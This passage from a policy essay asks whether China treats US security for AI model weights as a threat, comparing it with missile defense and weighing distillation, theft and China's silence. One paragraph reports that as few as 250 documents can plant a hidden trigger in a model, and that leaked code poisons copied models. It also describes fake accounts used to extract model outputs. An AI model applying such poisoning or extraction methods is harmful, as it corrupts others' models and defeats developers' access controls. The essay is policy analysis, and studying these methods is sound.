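The ministry also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted to suppress Chinese AI companies under the pretext of targeting distillation, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). This sounds like a warning about sanctions, which the US Treasury secretary had threatened in July. The threat does not cover American companies improving their security.

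The ministry could have given that warning, because the question it was answering included the advisory's recommendation that American companies take defensive measures. It came closest to criticizing such measures when it said that some companies' user agreements contain unfair terms, including broad geographical restrictions, which is a complaint about being excluded as a customer.

None of these Chinese replies describes the protection of model weights as a threat. They are limited evidence, because they all responded to accusations about distillation, and Chinese deterrence specialists may have taken a different view elsewhere. Still, Chinese officials in the distillation dispute talk about monopoly, competition and double standards, whereas Russia and China write about first strikes and weakened retaliation when they discuss missile defenses such as Golden Dome.

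### How much do rivals depend on theft?

China would have more reason to fear weight security if it relied on stolen weights, though there is little public evidence that it does. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by experts from many countries, reports no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. But thefts can go unnoticed, and a company that discovers one may choose not to announce it.

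Theft was still a concern in Congress when Representative Ro Khanna wrote to five AI developers in letters dated September 30, 2026. The letters do not add a confirmed case of weight theft, but there are known cases involving other secrets. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that American prosecutors indicted a Google engineer in 2024 over AI trade secrets.

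The evidence of distillation is much stronger. According to an article in Just Security, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in February 2026 of opening more than 24,000 fake accounts and holding over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, perhaps few enough for many to pass as ordinary customers. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

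Accounts differ on how much these exchanges helped. The joint advisory described distillation as "the core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. It also said that this strategy lets companies develop models faster and at lower cost, according to AFP's *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* (2026). Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks many people in Washington overestimate distillation's importance. He attributes DeepSeek R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and considers Moonshot's work on coordinating AI agents homegrown. He expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

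Fedasiuk wants the United States to sanction Chinese companies that obtain access by fraud. The agencies presumably know more than he does about what the companies took, but counting exchanges doesn't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without those exchanges.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party sided more with the agencies. After a seven-month investigation, they concluded in a joint report on November 20, 2026, that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. None of the report's five main findings alleges the theft of weights. The committees' chairmen also cite an American developer's assessment that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete tools for breaking into computers at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months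 earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release. If the assessment is right, a Chinese company nearly caught up in an important field within months, without any publicly known theft of weights.

Distillation also reduces what a rival loses when the weights are secure. In the earlier theft example, B trailed by 12 months when it relied on its own work, and weight security added four and a half months to its expected lag. Suppose that distillation cuts the 12 months to 8. With a 0.6 chance of stealing the weights, B's expected lag is:

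0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5 months

With a 0.1 chance, it is:

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.5 months

Weight security now delays B by only two and a half months. A country in B's position has less reason to complain about weight security and more reason to defend its companies' access to the models' outputs. China has done roughly this.

China may also want American technology less than Americans assume. Lohn told the congressional commission in April 2026 that China is racing to "maximize reach" by offering free models that are good enough for many uses. China blocks American AI services with its Great Firewall. The United States loosened its export controls on AI chips in late 2025, but the US commerce secretary told the Senate in April 2026 that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips. If China's government had believed that the best American AI would soon decide its survival, it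 would probably have been more willing to accept American technology.

China has a reason to be wary of stolen models, too, because its engineers could not be sure whether anything was hidden in them. Lohn notes that in studies, as few as 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. Leaked Anthropic code also included a routine for poisoning models built to copy the company's product.

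Still, Lohn calls China's incentives mixed. Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, and he thinks the motives for stealing models are growing as the models become useful for cyberattacks. Mythos gave China another motive because outsiders could not try it, so in Lohn's view China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. Withholding a powerful model may therefore provoke more espionage for weight security to stop, even if it provokes nothing worse.

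### Why China might say nothing

If China doesn't regard weight security as a threat, it has no reason to protest. But it might also stay silent because the security is still too weak to matter. None of the leading American developers has promised, on its own, to keep out the strongest states, and if Chinese intelligence agencies expect to get in when they need to, they have lost nothing so far.

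Russia and China condemned Golden Dome before it was operational. For years, Americans have publicly called for AI security that can withstand state attackers, and China could have condemned those calls too. But Golden Dome was a presidential order, while most plans for stronger weight security come from companies and think tanks. China's response would be more revealing if the US government paid for sealed datacenters built to keep out foreign intelligence agencies.

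China might also be unwilling to admit that it relies on theft. A nuclear state can protest against missile defense without revealing anything new, because everyone knows that it has missiles and intends them to get through. A government that protested against the security around a foreign company's model weights would be admitting that it wanted to steal them. China could defend distillation as a common technique, but it has no similarly respectable way to describe copying a competitor's weights.

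Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that China privately sees strong weight security as a serious threat. If it does, embarrassment and the weakness of current security give it an 80% chance of saying nothing. If it doesn't, the chance is 95%. After observing silence, the probability that China sees a threat is:

0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.27

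The silence has hardly changed the estimate. Silence would be much stronger evidence in missile defense, where a worried state has strong reason to speak up. If such a state had only a 10% chance of staying silent, the same calculation would give 0.04.

China's actions would be better evidence than its statements. After a large improvement in American weight security, it might recruit more insiders, begin a crash program of its own, or prepare to sabotage American datacenters, all without admitting it. Even if these actions were detected, their cause might be hard to identify. China already has many reasons to spend more on AI, just as the Pentagon had reasons to want more warheads before it learned of the defenses around Moscow.
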